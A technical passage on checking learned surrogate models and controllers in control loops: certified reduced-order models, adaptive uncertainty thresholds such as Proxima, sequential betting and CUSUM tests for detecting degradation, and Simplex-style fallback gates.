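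*A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs* (Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict these weights. The predicted weights describe a complete solution that can be inserted into the equations, so the reduced model's error bound applies to them as well. This would not be possible if the model predicted only the final output, such as the temperature of one room.

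### From the learned model to the full simulation

The method of Haasdonk and colleagues handles each new setting as follows, where ε is the largest error the user accepts:

1. The learned model predicts the weights, and the computer calculates the error bound. If it is at most ε, the loop uses the prediction.
2. Otherwise the reduced model solves for the weights. If the bound is now at most ε, the loop uses this answer and adds it to the learned model's training data.
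3. Otherwise the full simulation runs. Its solution supplies new shapes for the reduced model, and the learned model is trained again.

Every answer is therefore within ε of the full simulation, however badly the learned model was trained. The method can start without any shapes or training data, and the first setting then goes to the full simulation. *Application of an adaptive model hierarchy to parametrized optimal control problems* (2024) uses the same three levels to compute control commands.

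Haasdonk and colleagues first tested the method on a search for two parameters of a chemical flow through a pipe. One full simulation had about two million unknowns and took 3.4 hours. The search needed 157 evaluations, of which the full simulation handled 4, the reduced model 22 and the learned model 131. The search finished in just under 24 hours, whereas 157 full simulations would have taken about 22 days. Little of this saving came from the learned model, because training it took about as much time as it saved.

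It was more useful in the second test, which estimated the average temperature of a room for 10,000 random combinations of 28 wall, door and heater properties. The full simulation took 216 s on average, the reduced model 4.9 s and the learned model 2.1 s. After 12 full simulations, the reduced model was accurate enough to take over. The learned model's answer passed for 35.9% of settings after its first training, 59.4% after the second and 97.6% after the third. By these averages, 10,000 full simulations would have taken 25 days. Most of the saving came from the reduced model, which would have cut the total to about 14 hours when combined with the full simulation. Adding the learned model cut it to about 9 hours, including training.

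The user still has to choose the tolerance ε, and an answer that provably meets it can be too inaccurate for its purpose. In a smaller version of the pipe problem, the search failed to converge with ε = 0.015 but succeeded with ε = 0.0125. Haasdonk and colleagues could find a value that worked only by trial and error. For the large problem, they therefore started with a loose tolerance and divided it by ten when the search stopped making progress.

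### Where bounds are available

A reduced model works badly when the solution contains a sharp feature that moves, because each position of the feature needs its own shapes. Kleikamp, Lazar and Muñoz (2026), in *Overcoming slow Kolmogorov width decay in parametric optimal control*, avoid the reduced model for such problems and compute the residual of a neural network's answer in the full equations. One of their tasks is to heat a surface so that its temperature matches a target pattern at a fixed time. The best control follows from a single unknown field φ, which solves

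(I + cW)φ = cy.

Here y describes the target, c is the weight given to missing it, and the computer applies W by simulating the plant once backwards and once forwards in time. For any field v, the inner product ⟨Wv, v⟩ is zero or more, so

‖v + cWv‖² = ‖v‖² + 2c⟨Wv, v⟩ + c²‖Wv‖² ≥ ‖v‖².

The operator I + cW therefore never shortens a vector, so γ is at least 1 and the error in φ is at most the residual. Computing the residual takes one application of W. An iterative solver needs at least one application per iteration, so checking an answer takes about as much computation as one solver iteration. In the tests, the network was more accurate than all the methods it was compared with, including a reduced model.

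Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that learned world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions, lack such error bounds, and that this keeps them out of power grids and other systems that must not fail. Ghosh proposes admitting a model to such a control loop only if, for every action, it can either predict the result within a certified tolerance or signal that it cannot. An older reduced model for cooling a data centre came close to this. It summarised about 100 temperature sensors in ten or fewer numbers and provided an error bound before each prediction. The bound was a few per cent within the range of its data and about 10% outside it, and predictions were considered valid for only some tens of seconds. By contrast, Ghosh calls disagreement between several networks "a diagnostic, not a certificate".

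The networks of Haasdonk and Kleikamp partly answer this, since each of their predictions comes with a proven bound. But the proof requires inserting the prediction into the equations of the full simulation, which in both cases are linear and known exactly. A network that predicts the next camera image of a moving car has no comparable equations. Like a proof done in advance, the bound also depends on the equations being right for the real plant.

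### Setting the threshold of an uncertainty score

Without a bound on the error, a loop can run the expensive check whenever an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. One common score is the distance from the current input to the nearest input on which the reference has already been run. Another is the disagreement between several networks trained on different samples of the data. Neither score equals the true error, so the user has to find out which score corresponds to an acceptable error, and this can change while the loop runs.

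*Proxima* (Zamora, Ward and colleagues, 2021) therefore adjusts the threshold by feedback. The user sets a target for the average error. If the distance score is below the threshold, Proxima uses the learned component. Otherwise it runs both the reference and the learned component, uses the reference's answer and records the difference between the two. Proxima lowers the threshold when recent differences are too large, sending more steps to the reference, and raises it when they are small.

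To decide how far to move the threshold θ, Proxima assumes that the average error μ is proportional to it, μ = aθ. If μ(k) is the average error at recent checks and μ* is the target, the threshold has to change by (μ* − μ(k))/a, so

θ(k + 1) = θ(k) − (μ(k) − μ*)/a.

Suppose the target is 0.002 eV, the recent average is 0.003 eV and *a* is 0.01 eV per unit of distance. The threshold then falls by 0.1, for instance from 0.4 to 0.3. Proxima re-estimates *a* from recent checks as the simulation proceeds, and limits how far the threshold can move at once.

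*Will it blend?* (Tynes, Chard and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the rule, which multiplies the error difference by the coefficient instead of dividing by it. This is correct if the coefficient is the reciprocal, the change in score per unit of error, as it would be in a regression that predicts the score from the error. Engineers who copy the rule have to check which coefficient their regression gives. In the example, multiplying by 0.01 instead of dividing by it would lower the threshold by only 0.00001, and the controller would have almost no effect.

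Zamora and colleagues tested Proxima on a methane molecule. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation made a small random change to the positions of the atoms, calculated the energy and accepted or rejected the change. The reference calculation took about half a second per energy. For comparison, they ran a version with a fixed threshold, which they had chosen after trying 221 combinations of settings at 500 and 1,000 K. Only four combinations met the limits on error and time at both temperatures.

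The best of these still exceeded the error target at every temperature above 600 K, and by more than 50% at 1,000 K. The tuning runs replayed a recorded path of the molecule, but in the final runs the learned component's answers influenced the path. This may be why a setting that passed at 1,000 K in tuning failed there in the final runs. Proxima stayed within the target at all ten temperatures from 100 to 1,000 K. Its speedups, including retraining time, ranged from 1.02 to 5.52 times, with a harmonic mean of 1.64. The highest speedup came with the loosest error target, so a user who needs very accurate energies gains little.

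Current systems still use scores in this way. *Autonomous atomistic—continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (Abdulah, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2026) simulates a vapour that forms a crystal layer on a surface. The fluid simulation needs the rate at which the surface absorbs or releases each of six substances. An atom-by-atom simulation can calculate these rates but is up to thousands of times slower, so a learned model predicts them, with a variance for each. If the variance is too high, the atom-by-atom simulation runs for the current conditions and its result is added to the training data.

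This reduced the number of atomistic simulations by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With a cautious variance limit, the total amounts were typically within 10% to 20% of those from running the atomistic simulation every time. A limit of zero would reproduce that result exactly, and an infinite limit would mean never checking. For limits in between, the limit controls the error only indirectly, so engineers have to run the reference to find out how accurate the results are. Globus Labs' *Cascade* extends Proxima to distributed computing so it can make full use of large computer systems.

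### When switching itself causes errors

In the methane simulation, the physical result is an average over many random steps. Tynes and colleagues studied a harder case, molecular dynamics, in which forces move the atoms and each step continues the motion from the last. They simulated 63 silicon atoms at 800 K for 2,048 steps. The reference calculated the forces for the first 1,024 steps, and these data were used to train two neural networks. Proxima then chose between the networks and the reference, using the disagreement between the networks as its score.

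The density of the silicon was within 0.11% of the value from a simulation that used only the reference, and the run was 1.57 times as fast. Since the reference had to run for the whole first half, even an instantaneous learned component could only have doubled the speed. But the silicon's volume oscillated with a period of about 10 steps, which did not happen with the reference alone. The networks and the reference give slightly different forces, so each abrupt switch between them jolted the simulated material slightly. The method that kept the pressure constant has a kind of momentum, so the effect of each jolt outlasted the switch.

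Proxima+Blend removes the jolts by changing over gradually. It keeps a counter i between 0 and n. At each step the counter rises by one if the score is below the threshold and falls by one otherwise. The simulation then uses the force

λS + (1 − λ)F, with λ = ½(1 − cos(πi/n)),

where S is the learned component's force and F the reference's. (The paper's list of steps has the threshold test the wrong way round, and its printed formula omits the ½, without which λ would reach 2. The pseudocode has the test right.) With n = 10, the first step towards the learned component gives it a weight of only 2.4%. The reference has to run whenever λ is below 1, so a partly blended step saves no time. Even so, the complete runs were only slightly slower than with abrupt switching, and the false oscillations disappeared.

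The difference was larger in a second experiment, which measured how often an atom jumps into a gap in the crystal at 1,573 K. The reference simulation gave 2.68 jumps per picosecond, Proxima with abrupt switching gave 5.06, and Proxima+Blend gave 2.80. With abrupt switching, the rate was nearly twice the correct value even though the controller had met its error target. Tynes and colleagues noticed the mistake only because they had also run a full simulation, which users of such a method often cannot run.

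The controller did not always meet its target either. In the density experiment, the median force error was below the target of 0.9 eV/Å, but a few very large errors pushed the mean above it. Even meeting a target for the average error does not rule out large errors on individual steps, which cause accidents in a loop that moves a real machine.

### Errors with low scores

A score can be low even where the learned component is wrong. Two networks trained on overlapping data may make the same mistake and so agree. An input may be close to a known one but have a very different correct answer, for example if the plant's behaviour changes suddenly between the two.

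Suppose a loop runs for 1,000 steps. At 900 of them the score is low and the learned component is wrong 2% of the time, which makes 18 errors. At the other 100 the score is high and the component is wrong 20% of the time, which makes 20 errors. If the loop checks only the high-scoring steps, it finds 20 of the 38 errors. The score is useful, since 100 checks at random steps would find only about four. But the loop misses the other 18 errors, and the check results can't reveal them, because the results would be the same whether the error rate at low scores was zero or 10%.

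Proxima's basic rule has this weakness because it records errors only at steps where the score exceeds the threshold. If errors grow with the score, the recorded average is higher than the average over the steps left to the learned component, so the controller is overly cautious. If they don't, the controller adjusts its threshold without any data from the steps left to the learned component. The threshold may also rise above every score that occurs, which stops the checks and leaves no new measurements that could lower it again.

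Audits fill this gap by checking steps chosen at random, however low their scores. Tynes and colleagues include them as an option in Proxima, and in the density experiment they made the reference run at least 20% of the time. Random selection matters because checking every twentieth step, though simpler, would always test the same phase of the motion if the plant moved in a cycle of 20 steps.

Suppose the loop in the example also audits each low-scoring step with a probability of 5%. That adds about 45 checks and finds, on average, 0.9 of the 18 hidden errors. Audits are therefore mainly useful for estimating how many errors the loop is missing.

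### Weighting the results

The checks in the example are not a fair sample of the steps. About 145 checks find about 21 errors, a rate of 14%, whereas the true rate over all steps is 3.8%. To correct for this, engineers can count each error they find as 1 divided by the probability that the loop would check that step. An error at a high score counts once, because the loop checks all those steps. An error found by a 5% audit counts 20 times, because for each error the audits find, they miss 19 others on average.

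This method is called inverse-probability weighting. If a step has an error and a probability p of being checked, it contributes 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is 1 on average. The expected total is therefore the true number of errors, whether the score is good or bad. The loop has to record p at the time of each decision, and p must be above zero at every step, because weighting can't account for errors in steps that the loop would never check.

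The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in a single run. Auditing 5% of steps has a 40% chance of missing all 18 hidden errors, which gives an estimate of 20. The estimate is 40 if the audits find one hidden error and 60 if they find two. When audits are independent, each hidden error adds (1 − p)/p to the variance, so the standard deviation is √(18 × 19), or about 18 errors. Over 100,000 steps with the same error rates, the expected total is 3,800 and the standard deviation is about 185, or 5% of the total.

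Engineers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by moving some of them to low-scoring steps. The variance is smallest when the probability of a check is proportional to the square root of the error rate. With error rates of 2% for low-scoring steps and 20% for high-scoring ones, 145 checks then cover about 12% and 38% of those steps, respectively. This reduces the standard deviation from 18 to 13 errors, but the loop catches only about 10 errors instead of 21. If the loop can still correct an answer before using it, checking every high-scoring step is usually better, even though the estimate is less precise.

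Audits also limit how much time the learned component can save. If it is s times as fast as the reference and the loop audits a share q of its steps, the speedup is at most

1/(q + 1/s).

In the silicon simulation, the networks were about 20 times as fast as the reference. Auditing 20% of the steps limits the speedup after training to a factor of 4, auditing 5% limits it to 10, and auditing 1% limits it to about 17. Low audit rates are therefore attractive for fast components, but it then takes longer to collect enough audits for a useful estimate. If the learned component gets worse in the meantime, an average over the whole period hides the change, so engineers need tests that they can apply after every audit.

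## How do a few checks reveal that the learned component has become worse?

Suppose the cart's learned controller chooses a wrong command at 1% of steps until brake wear raises the rate to 5%. Engineers audit only a small random sample of these steps and find an error only occasionally. They need a rule that triggers an alarm soon after the error rate rises but seldom while it is still 1%.

An ordinary statistical test assumes that engineers fix the number of checks in advance and look at the result once, as the rule of three does. Suppose such a test gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and engineers apply it to every new batch of 100 checks. After 100 batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Repeating the test on all the results so far after each check also raises the chance of a false alarm, and in a long enough run one is practically certain.

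### Betting against the learned component

A sequential test lets engineers look after every check. One version imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each check that the learned component has made an error. Let ε be the error rate that engineers tolerate, and let z be 1 if the check finds an error and 0 if not. Each check multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ is the stake. The gambler has to choose it before the check, between 0 and 1/ε, so that the wealth never becomes negative. As long as the probability of an error is at most ε at every check, this factor averages at most 1, and no way of choosing the stakes makes the wealth grow on average. If the component gets worse, a suitable stake makes it grow exponentially.

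The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches a threshold, for example 100. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 in a game that does not favour them has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100, however long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 100 would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in such a game. The limit on the false-alarm probability therefore covers the whole run, however often engineers look at the wealth.

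Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, compared this test with a simple running average. In one experiment, a program had to flag images that did not belong to the classes it knew, and the share of such images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The tolerated error rate and the permitted false-alarm probability were both 10%. A running average over the last 50 results raised the alarm 77 steps after the true error rate passed the limit, but it gave more false alarms than permitted at 71% of the program's possible settings. The betting test took 349 steps and gave no false alarms in 50 trials per setting.

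The results were similar for recordings from a naval gas turbine with a slowly degrading compressor. The betting test took a mean of 394 steps to raise an alarm and the running average took 146, but the running average gave at least one false alarm at 54% of the settings. In all these tests, the monitor received the correct answer at every step, whereas a loop with expensive checks receives it only occasionally.

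### How long an alarm takes

For the cart, ε is 1%, and the best stake against a rate of 5% is about 4.04. An error then multiplies the wealth by 5, which is 5% divided by 1%, and a clean check multiplies it by 0.96, which is 95% divided by 99%. After the change, the logarithm of the wealth grows per check by an average of

0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041.

Statisticians call this the evidence per check and measure it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A wealth of 100 corresponds to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the alarm should take about 112 checks. The true average is somewhat higher, though below about 150, because the wealth usually overshoots the threshold at the last error.

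If the loop checks one step in 50, 112 checks take 5,600 steps, or 112 seconds at 50 steps a second. The controller makes about 280 errors in that time, and a cart a few metres from the wall can hit it within a second or two. Detection is therefore too slow to protect the cart, so the gate or the stored plan still has to keep it safe through each error. Engineers can use the alarm instead of a fixed maintenance schedule to decide when to retrain the controller, enlarge the margin or lower the speed limit.

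The delay depends mostly on how much worse the component gets. The table assumes a previous error rate of 1%, the best stake for each new rate and one check per second.

| New error rate | Evidence per check | Checks until the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 nats | 1,177 | 20 min |
| 3% | 0.013 nats | 350 | 6 min |
| 5% | 0.041 nats | 112 | 2 min |
| 20% | 0.43 nats | 11 | 11 s |

Cutting the probability of a false alarm from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of checks needed, because that number is proportional to the logarithm of one over the probability, and ln 10,000 is twice ln 100.

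Engineers do not know the new error rate in advance. If they choose the stake for 5% and the rate rises only to 3%, the alarm takes about 556 checks, compared with 350 for a stake chosen for 3%. At 2%, the gambler loses money on average, and the alarm may never come. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the stake to the average and variance of earlier results. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, instead divides the initial wealth among several fixed stakes. With ten equal shares, the best share must grow by a factor of 1,000 rather than 100. That adds 2.3 nats, or 56 checks at an error rate of 5%, but the test works over a wide range of rates.

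### When the component gets worse late in the run

A gambler with a fixed stake loses money while the component is still good. At an error rate of 1%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.025 per check, or 25 after 1,000 checks. Once the component becomes worse, it takes about 600 checks at the new error rate to recover this loss before the wealth can grow towards the threshold. This is also why Timans and colleagues' bound on the detection delay grows with the time before the change. Their adjustable stake reduces the loss because it drops to zero while the observed error rate is below the tolerated one.

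The classical remedy is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which resets the wealth to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1. But each reset adds wealth the gambler didn't win, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Cao proves two weaker guarantees for an alarm threshold A. A false alarm takes at least A checks on average, and the chance of one within the first m checks is at most m/A.

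With A = 100 and one check per second, the guaranteed average time before a false alarm is only 100 seconds. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% during an eight-hour day of 28,800 checks, engineers have to set A to 2.88 million. The natural logarithm of that threshold is 14.9 nats, so the alarm comes about 360 checks, or six minutes, after the error rate rises to 5%.

Engineers often specify only the average time to a false alarm, and Cao gives an example of how this can mislead. At the start of each run, a monitor has a 99% chance of sounding the alarm immediately. Otherwise, it checks every step and waits for a threshold 100 times as high. On average, the monitor checks only 1% of steps, and the rare long runs raise the average time to a false alarm enough to meet the requirement, even though 99% of runs begin with a false alarm.

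Another option is to find the CUSUM threshold by simulation, but the threshold then depends on the length of the simulated runs. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, set thresholds for CUSUM and a related test so that about 5% of 5,000-step runs would give a false alarm. In runs of 20,000 steps, 19% to 27% gave one. Their betting test, which never resets the wealth, stayed at 3.6%, but it was less sensitive to small changes: when the error rate rose from 10% to 12.3%, it detected 60% of cases within the 5,000 steps, compared with 92% to 94% for the classical tests, which had the advantage of being given the new rate. For rises to 14.6% or more, all three tests detected about 98% of cases.

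### Checking more often after an error

So far, the checks have been spread evenly over the run. A loop can detect a change sooner with the same average number of checks if it checks rarely while the results are good and often when they look suspicious. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) presents a test called DE-CuSum that does this. It keeps a score like the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. While the score is above zero, the test uses every observation. When the score falls below zero, the test skips observations, and it skips more of them the further the score has fallen.

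Suppose the cart's 0.3 s checks can run back to back. A clean check at a score of zero lowers the score to −0.041, and the loop then pauses its checks for about 1.2 s. An error raises the score by 1.6, and the loop then checks continuously until the alarm sounds or about 40 clean checks bring the score back below zero. At an error rate of 1%, the loop still averages one check per second. With the threshold for an eight-hour day, a rough calculation gives a delay of a little over two minutes between the error rate's rise to 5% and the alarm, compared with six minutes for evenly spread checks.

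Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that, for any fixed share of observations, DE-CuSum's detection delay approaches the best possible as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero. In their numerical comparisons, it performed much better than skipping observations at random. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) shows that, at the same threshold, DE-CuSum's false-alarm rate is no worse than that of CUSUM with every observation, because its score never exceeds CUSUM's. The original test requires engineers to know how the observations behave before and after the change, but *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) extends it to changes of unknown size.

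When checks are very rare, the delay also includes a wait that more frequent checking afterwards cannot remove. A change can come just after a check, and the loop learns nothing until the next one. Cao proves that if a rule times its checks only by earlier check results, its worst-case delay in steps is, to leading order, at least

ln A/D + 1/b,

where D is the evidence per check after the change and b the share of steps the loop may check in normal operation. The first term assumes a check at every step once the rule has become suspicious.

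With enough processors for that, the cart could undergo 1.44 million checks in an eight-hour day, so A has to be 144 million to keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%. The formula then gives 455 steps for the evidence and 50 for the wait, or about 10 seconds. Nobody has shown that a rule can be this fast, and even 10 seconds would be too slow to save the cart.

### What the unchecked steps can add

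The loop receives inputs at every step, even when no check is run. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), uses these inputs to get more information from each check. A second model, the proxy, predicts the correct answers, so the monitor can also estimate the error rate on unchecked inputs. The checked inputs show how far off these predictions are. The monitor combines both kinds of input using the control-variate formula given earlier for fast and slow simulations, with the proxy in place of the fast simulator. The estimate is correct on average as long as the monitor sets the proxy's weight using only earlier data. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since the start exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

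In the experiments, each step had one checked and 15 unchecked inputs, and the permitted false-alarm probability was 25%. For an image classifier facing increasing noise, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 when the monitor used the proxy and 800 when it used only the checked inputs. For a language model that received harder questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the proxy and 530 without it. The proxy shortened the delay by 20% for the classifier and 12% for the language model. Better proxies helped more, but a poor one with a fixed weight could make the alarm later than with no proxy.

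The average error rate since the start also reacts slowly to late changes. If a component runs for 10,000 steps with an error rate of 1% and then jumps to 5%, the average takes another 3,333 steps to reach 2%. A test of the current error rate, such as the one by Timans and colleagues, avoids this problem.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues also tested a version that checks only every *k*-th step, which is closer to a control loop with occasional checks. In an image test, it again raised an alarm earlier than using the checked steps alone. But its guarantee for the steps in between assumes that, after the change, the proxy does not flag many more harmless cases than before unless it also misses correspondingly many errors. Engineers cannot test this assumption on steps they never check. The betting test needs no such assumption if the gambler bets only at random audits and leaves the wealth unchanged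 at all other steps.

Inputs that can be observed without a check can be more useful for deciding when to check. Cao studied a rule that tracks the average input and starts checking intensively when that average shifts. The rule never raises an alarm because of unusual inputs alone, since the component may handle them well. For example, a model trained to predict incomes in California faced similarly large input changes in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

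When the error rate rose along with a change in the inputs, this rule needed 1,063 to 2,030 cases to detect the rise with a checking budget of 1% of cases, and slightly more, 1,245 to 2,230, with a budget of 0.2%. The best of three rules that used only past check results took about 3.5 times as long with the larger budget and over 12 times as long with the smaller one. Inputs can reveal a change between checks, whereas those three rules get new information only when a check is made.

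The rule doesn't start intensive checking if the component gets worse while its inputs look the same, as might happen when a cart's brakes wear. In a second task, on travel times, the rule missed such a change in all 500 runs of 200,000 cases with the 0.2% budget. A rule based on check results missed it in 2 runs, and a combination of the two rules missed it in 49. The rule also uses up checks on harmless changes. In Washington, where the model had improved, it triggered a check for more than 99.7% of cases. The budget limits checks only while the inputs stay as they were, so a control loop also needs a hard limit on how many checks it can start.

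### How a readjusting threshold can hide a change

Some learned components adjust themselves to keep their error rate constant. Proxima, for example, adjusts its threshold based on recent errors, and adaptive conformal filtering adjusts a safety margin in the same way. A monitor that tracks only the resulting error rate can therefore miss a harmful change.

Dubey and Huo demonstrated this with a language model that answered multiple-choice questions by returning a set of plausible options. A threshold determined how many of the ten options went into the set. A set counted as an error if it left out the correct answer, and the target error rate was 10%. When the questions switched to philosophy, the error rate with a fixed threshold rose to 48.6%, and the betting test raised an alarm. With a threshold that readjusted after every answer, the error rate was 10.7%, close to the 10.1% without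 the switch.

The readjusting version kept its error rate down by returning almost nine of the ten options, which made its answers nearly useless. It had already returned that many before the switch, so the number of options would not have revealed the change either. Engineers can keep a frozen copy of the original component and threshold, and apply the test to the copy's errors. This takes no extra use of the reference, because one correct answer is enough to judge both versions.

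Replacing the component creates a similar problem. If engineers certify with 95% confidence that each new version's error rate is acceptable, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 independent certificates is wrong. Dubey and Huo divide a single 5% allowance for error among all the certificates and carry the gambler's wealth over from one version to the next, so an operator cannot erase the evidence by installing an update.

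### From images and text to control loops

Most of these experiments used images, text or census data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues added a simulated radio channel and left robotics to future work. The turbine recordings come closest to a control loop, but the learned component only made predictions from them and did not influence the turbine. In a control loop, each action affects the next state, so successive errors are related.

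The betting test remains valid under such dependence as long as, at each check, the probability of an error given everything that happened before is at most ε. This is a strict condition for a control loop. Suppose the cart's controller is always wrong for one second when it crosses a certain stretch of track and almost never elsewhere, and that its average error rate is 1%. During that second, the probability of an error is close to 100%. The test may then sound an alarm even though the controller is no worse than on the previous crossing.

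How likely this is depends on the timing of the checks. Audits once a second find about one error per crossing, whereas a loop that responds to an error by checking every 0.3 s can find three or four. Three errors multiply the wealth by 125, which passes a threshold of 100. The faster DE-CuSum-style rules are therefore the most sensitive to clustered errors, and Banerjee and Veeravalli's optimality proof assumes independent observations. The prediction-powered estimate also needs several independent inputs from the same conditions at each step, but a single cart supplies only one state at a time.

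If an uncertainty score triggers the checks, the share of checks that find errors can rise or fall just because the trigger has moved. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, choosing between two image classifiers using a few labels. If the selection of images to label favours the worse classifier strongly enough, more labels make the wrong choice more certain. A detection test should therefore use random audits, or weight the other checks according to their probability of being triggered.

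Engineers can keep clustered errors from causing alarms by spacing the audits further apart than a typical cluster lasts, or by counting a whole run as one result, as they do when they test the loop in advance. Both methods slow detection. If a run lasts one minute and the share of runs with an error rises from 1% to 5%, an alarm needs 112 results, which take almost two hours to collect even if the reference checks every run from start to finish.

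## What should the loop do once a check has found an error?

A statistical alarm can take minutes or hours, but a single failed check requires a response at the next control step. The gate withholds the proposed action and the plant follows its stored safe plan, which keeps the cart from hitting the wall. But the learned controller will propose the same wrong action whenever the cart reaches a similar state. Engineers can choose from four corrections, and the slower ones remove more of the cause.

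| Correction | When it takes effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control to the fallback | Next control step | A fallback that is safe from the current state, and a rule for returning control |
| Make the gate stricter | Within a few checks | A record of how wrong earlier predictions were |
| Limit how far an optimiser relies on the model | Next optimisation | The reference's result for each new setting |
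| Relearn the component | Seconds to hours later | New data, computing time and safe control in the meantime |

### Returning control to the learned controller

In early versions of the Simplex architecture, the fallback stayed in charge until an operator re-enabled the main controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in charge, and returns control to it automatically.

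If the loop returned control to the retrained network as soon as the gate accepted one proposed action, the gate might reject the next one, and control would keep switching back and forth. Phan and colleagues use two stricter rules. One simulates the plant under the network for several steps and returns control only if the gate would accept every action. The other waits until the plant is far enough from the states in which the gate would intervene.

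One test of the distance rule used a simulated rover that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. From its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. It must also stay 0.2 m away from obstacles, plus 1 cm for what its sensors may miss. At full speed, the gate intervenes if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The fallback stops the rover, turns it in a clear direction and drives on until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover needs five control steps to cover the extra 0.4 m, so the gate cannot intervene again in the next four. This return distance affects only how often control switches, because the gate still checks every action.

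While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing actions that the rover does not execute. A simulation calculates where each action would have led, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network. An action that the gate would reject scores −20,000, and reaching the target scores 10,000. Every other action gets a small penalty that grows with the distance to the target.

Engineers could instead train the network on the fallback's actions, but it might then learn to perform as poorly as the fallback. A related method failed in a test with an inverted pendulum. Whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable action during training, the experimenters replaced it with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained with penalties never did, probably because only they had received feedback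 on bad actions.

In 10,000 rover runs, the fallback took over in 456 and drove for about 71,000 steps, each of which provided one training update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the gate from 1,000 starting positions. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. After the first 20,000 updates, 79 runs still had an unrecoverable action, and more runs timed out than before. The full 71,000 updates helped more than another three million steps of the original training, which did not concentrate on the situations the rover got into.

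The second test used an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Insulin cannot be removed once given, so the fallback can only turn off the pump, and the gate has to intervene before the patient's blood sugar falls too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network proposed an unrecoverable action in every run and the retrained network in none. By the rule of three, the retrained network's failure probability is below 0.3% per run. This bound applies only to the simulated patient, and Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real plant to future work.

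Later designs return control to the main controller sooner. Black-Box Simplex has no separate return rule, since the main controller regains control as soon as one of its plans passes. Synergistic Simplex requests a second proposal before it uses the fallback. The second proposal can correct an action within the same control step, but it doesn't fix the underlying mistake. Retraining is slower, and took 61 updates for the pancreas and about 71,000 for the rover.

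### Making the gate stricter

Handing over to the fallback works only if the gate detects the danger. If the gate relies on a learned certificate and a check shows that the certificate was too optimistic, the loop has to correct the gate. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with a method called adaptive conformal filtering.

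The adaptive gate works from camera images. A learned safety function scores each proposed action, and the score should be positive if the fallback can still keep the plant safe afterwards. An ordinary gate compares this score with a fixed threshold. The adaptive gate requires the score to exceed the threshold by a margin q, which depends on how wrong earlier scores were.

After each step, the loop recalculates the score using the state that the action led to. If the original score was higher, the difference is an over-estimate, which the loop adds to a list. It sets q so that only a share αₜ of the over-estimates on the list are larger. If the next over-estimate exceeds q, this counts as an error. The loop then updates the share:

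αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, α is the error rate the user accepts in the long run, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. In the car experiments, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. An error therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the gate stricter, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. When αₜ gets close to zero, q becomes infinite and the fallback takes over whatever the score. When αₜ exceeds 1, q is zero.

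The limit on the error rate follows from adding up the updates. If N errors occur in T steps, then

αₜ at the end = α₁ + λ(αT − N).

No over-estimate can exceed an infinite q, so errors stop once αₜ has fallen to zero, and it never drops below −λ. Therefore

N/T ≤ α + (α₁ + λ)/(λT).

If α₁ is also 0.2, the error rate is at most 25% over 100 steps and 20.5% over 1,000. These bounds hold for any sequence of states, even if the plant changes during the run.

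The proof limits only the average error rate, so the errors can all occur in a row. After 80 steps without an error, αₜ has risen from 0.2 to 1, and it can then take up to 25 consecutive errors to reach zero and force a switch to the fallback. At 50 steps a second, 25 errors last half a second, in which the cart can travel 1 m. A larger λ shortens this run of errors but makes the gate react more strongly to isolated ones.

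The average error rate also includes the steps when the fallback is in control. If the fallback is in control for 42% of the steps and all errors occur in the other 58%, an overall rate of 20% means that about 35% of the learned controller's steps are errors. Huriot and colleagues also state that the 20% limit applies to the learned controller's steps alone, but their proof does not show this.

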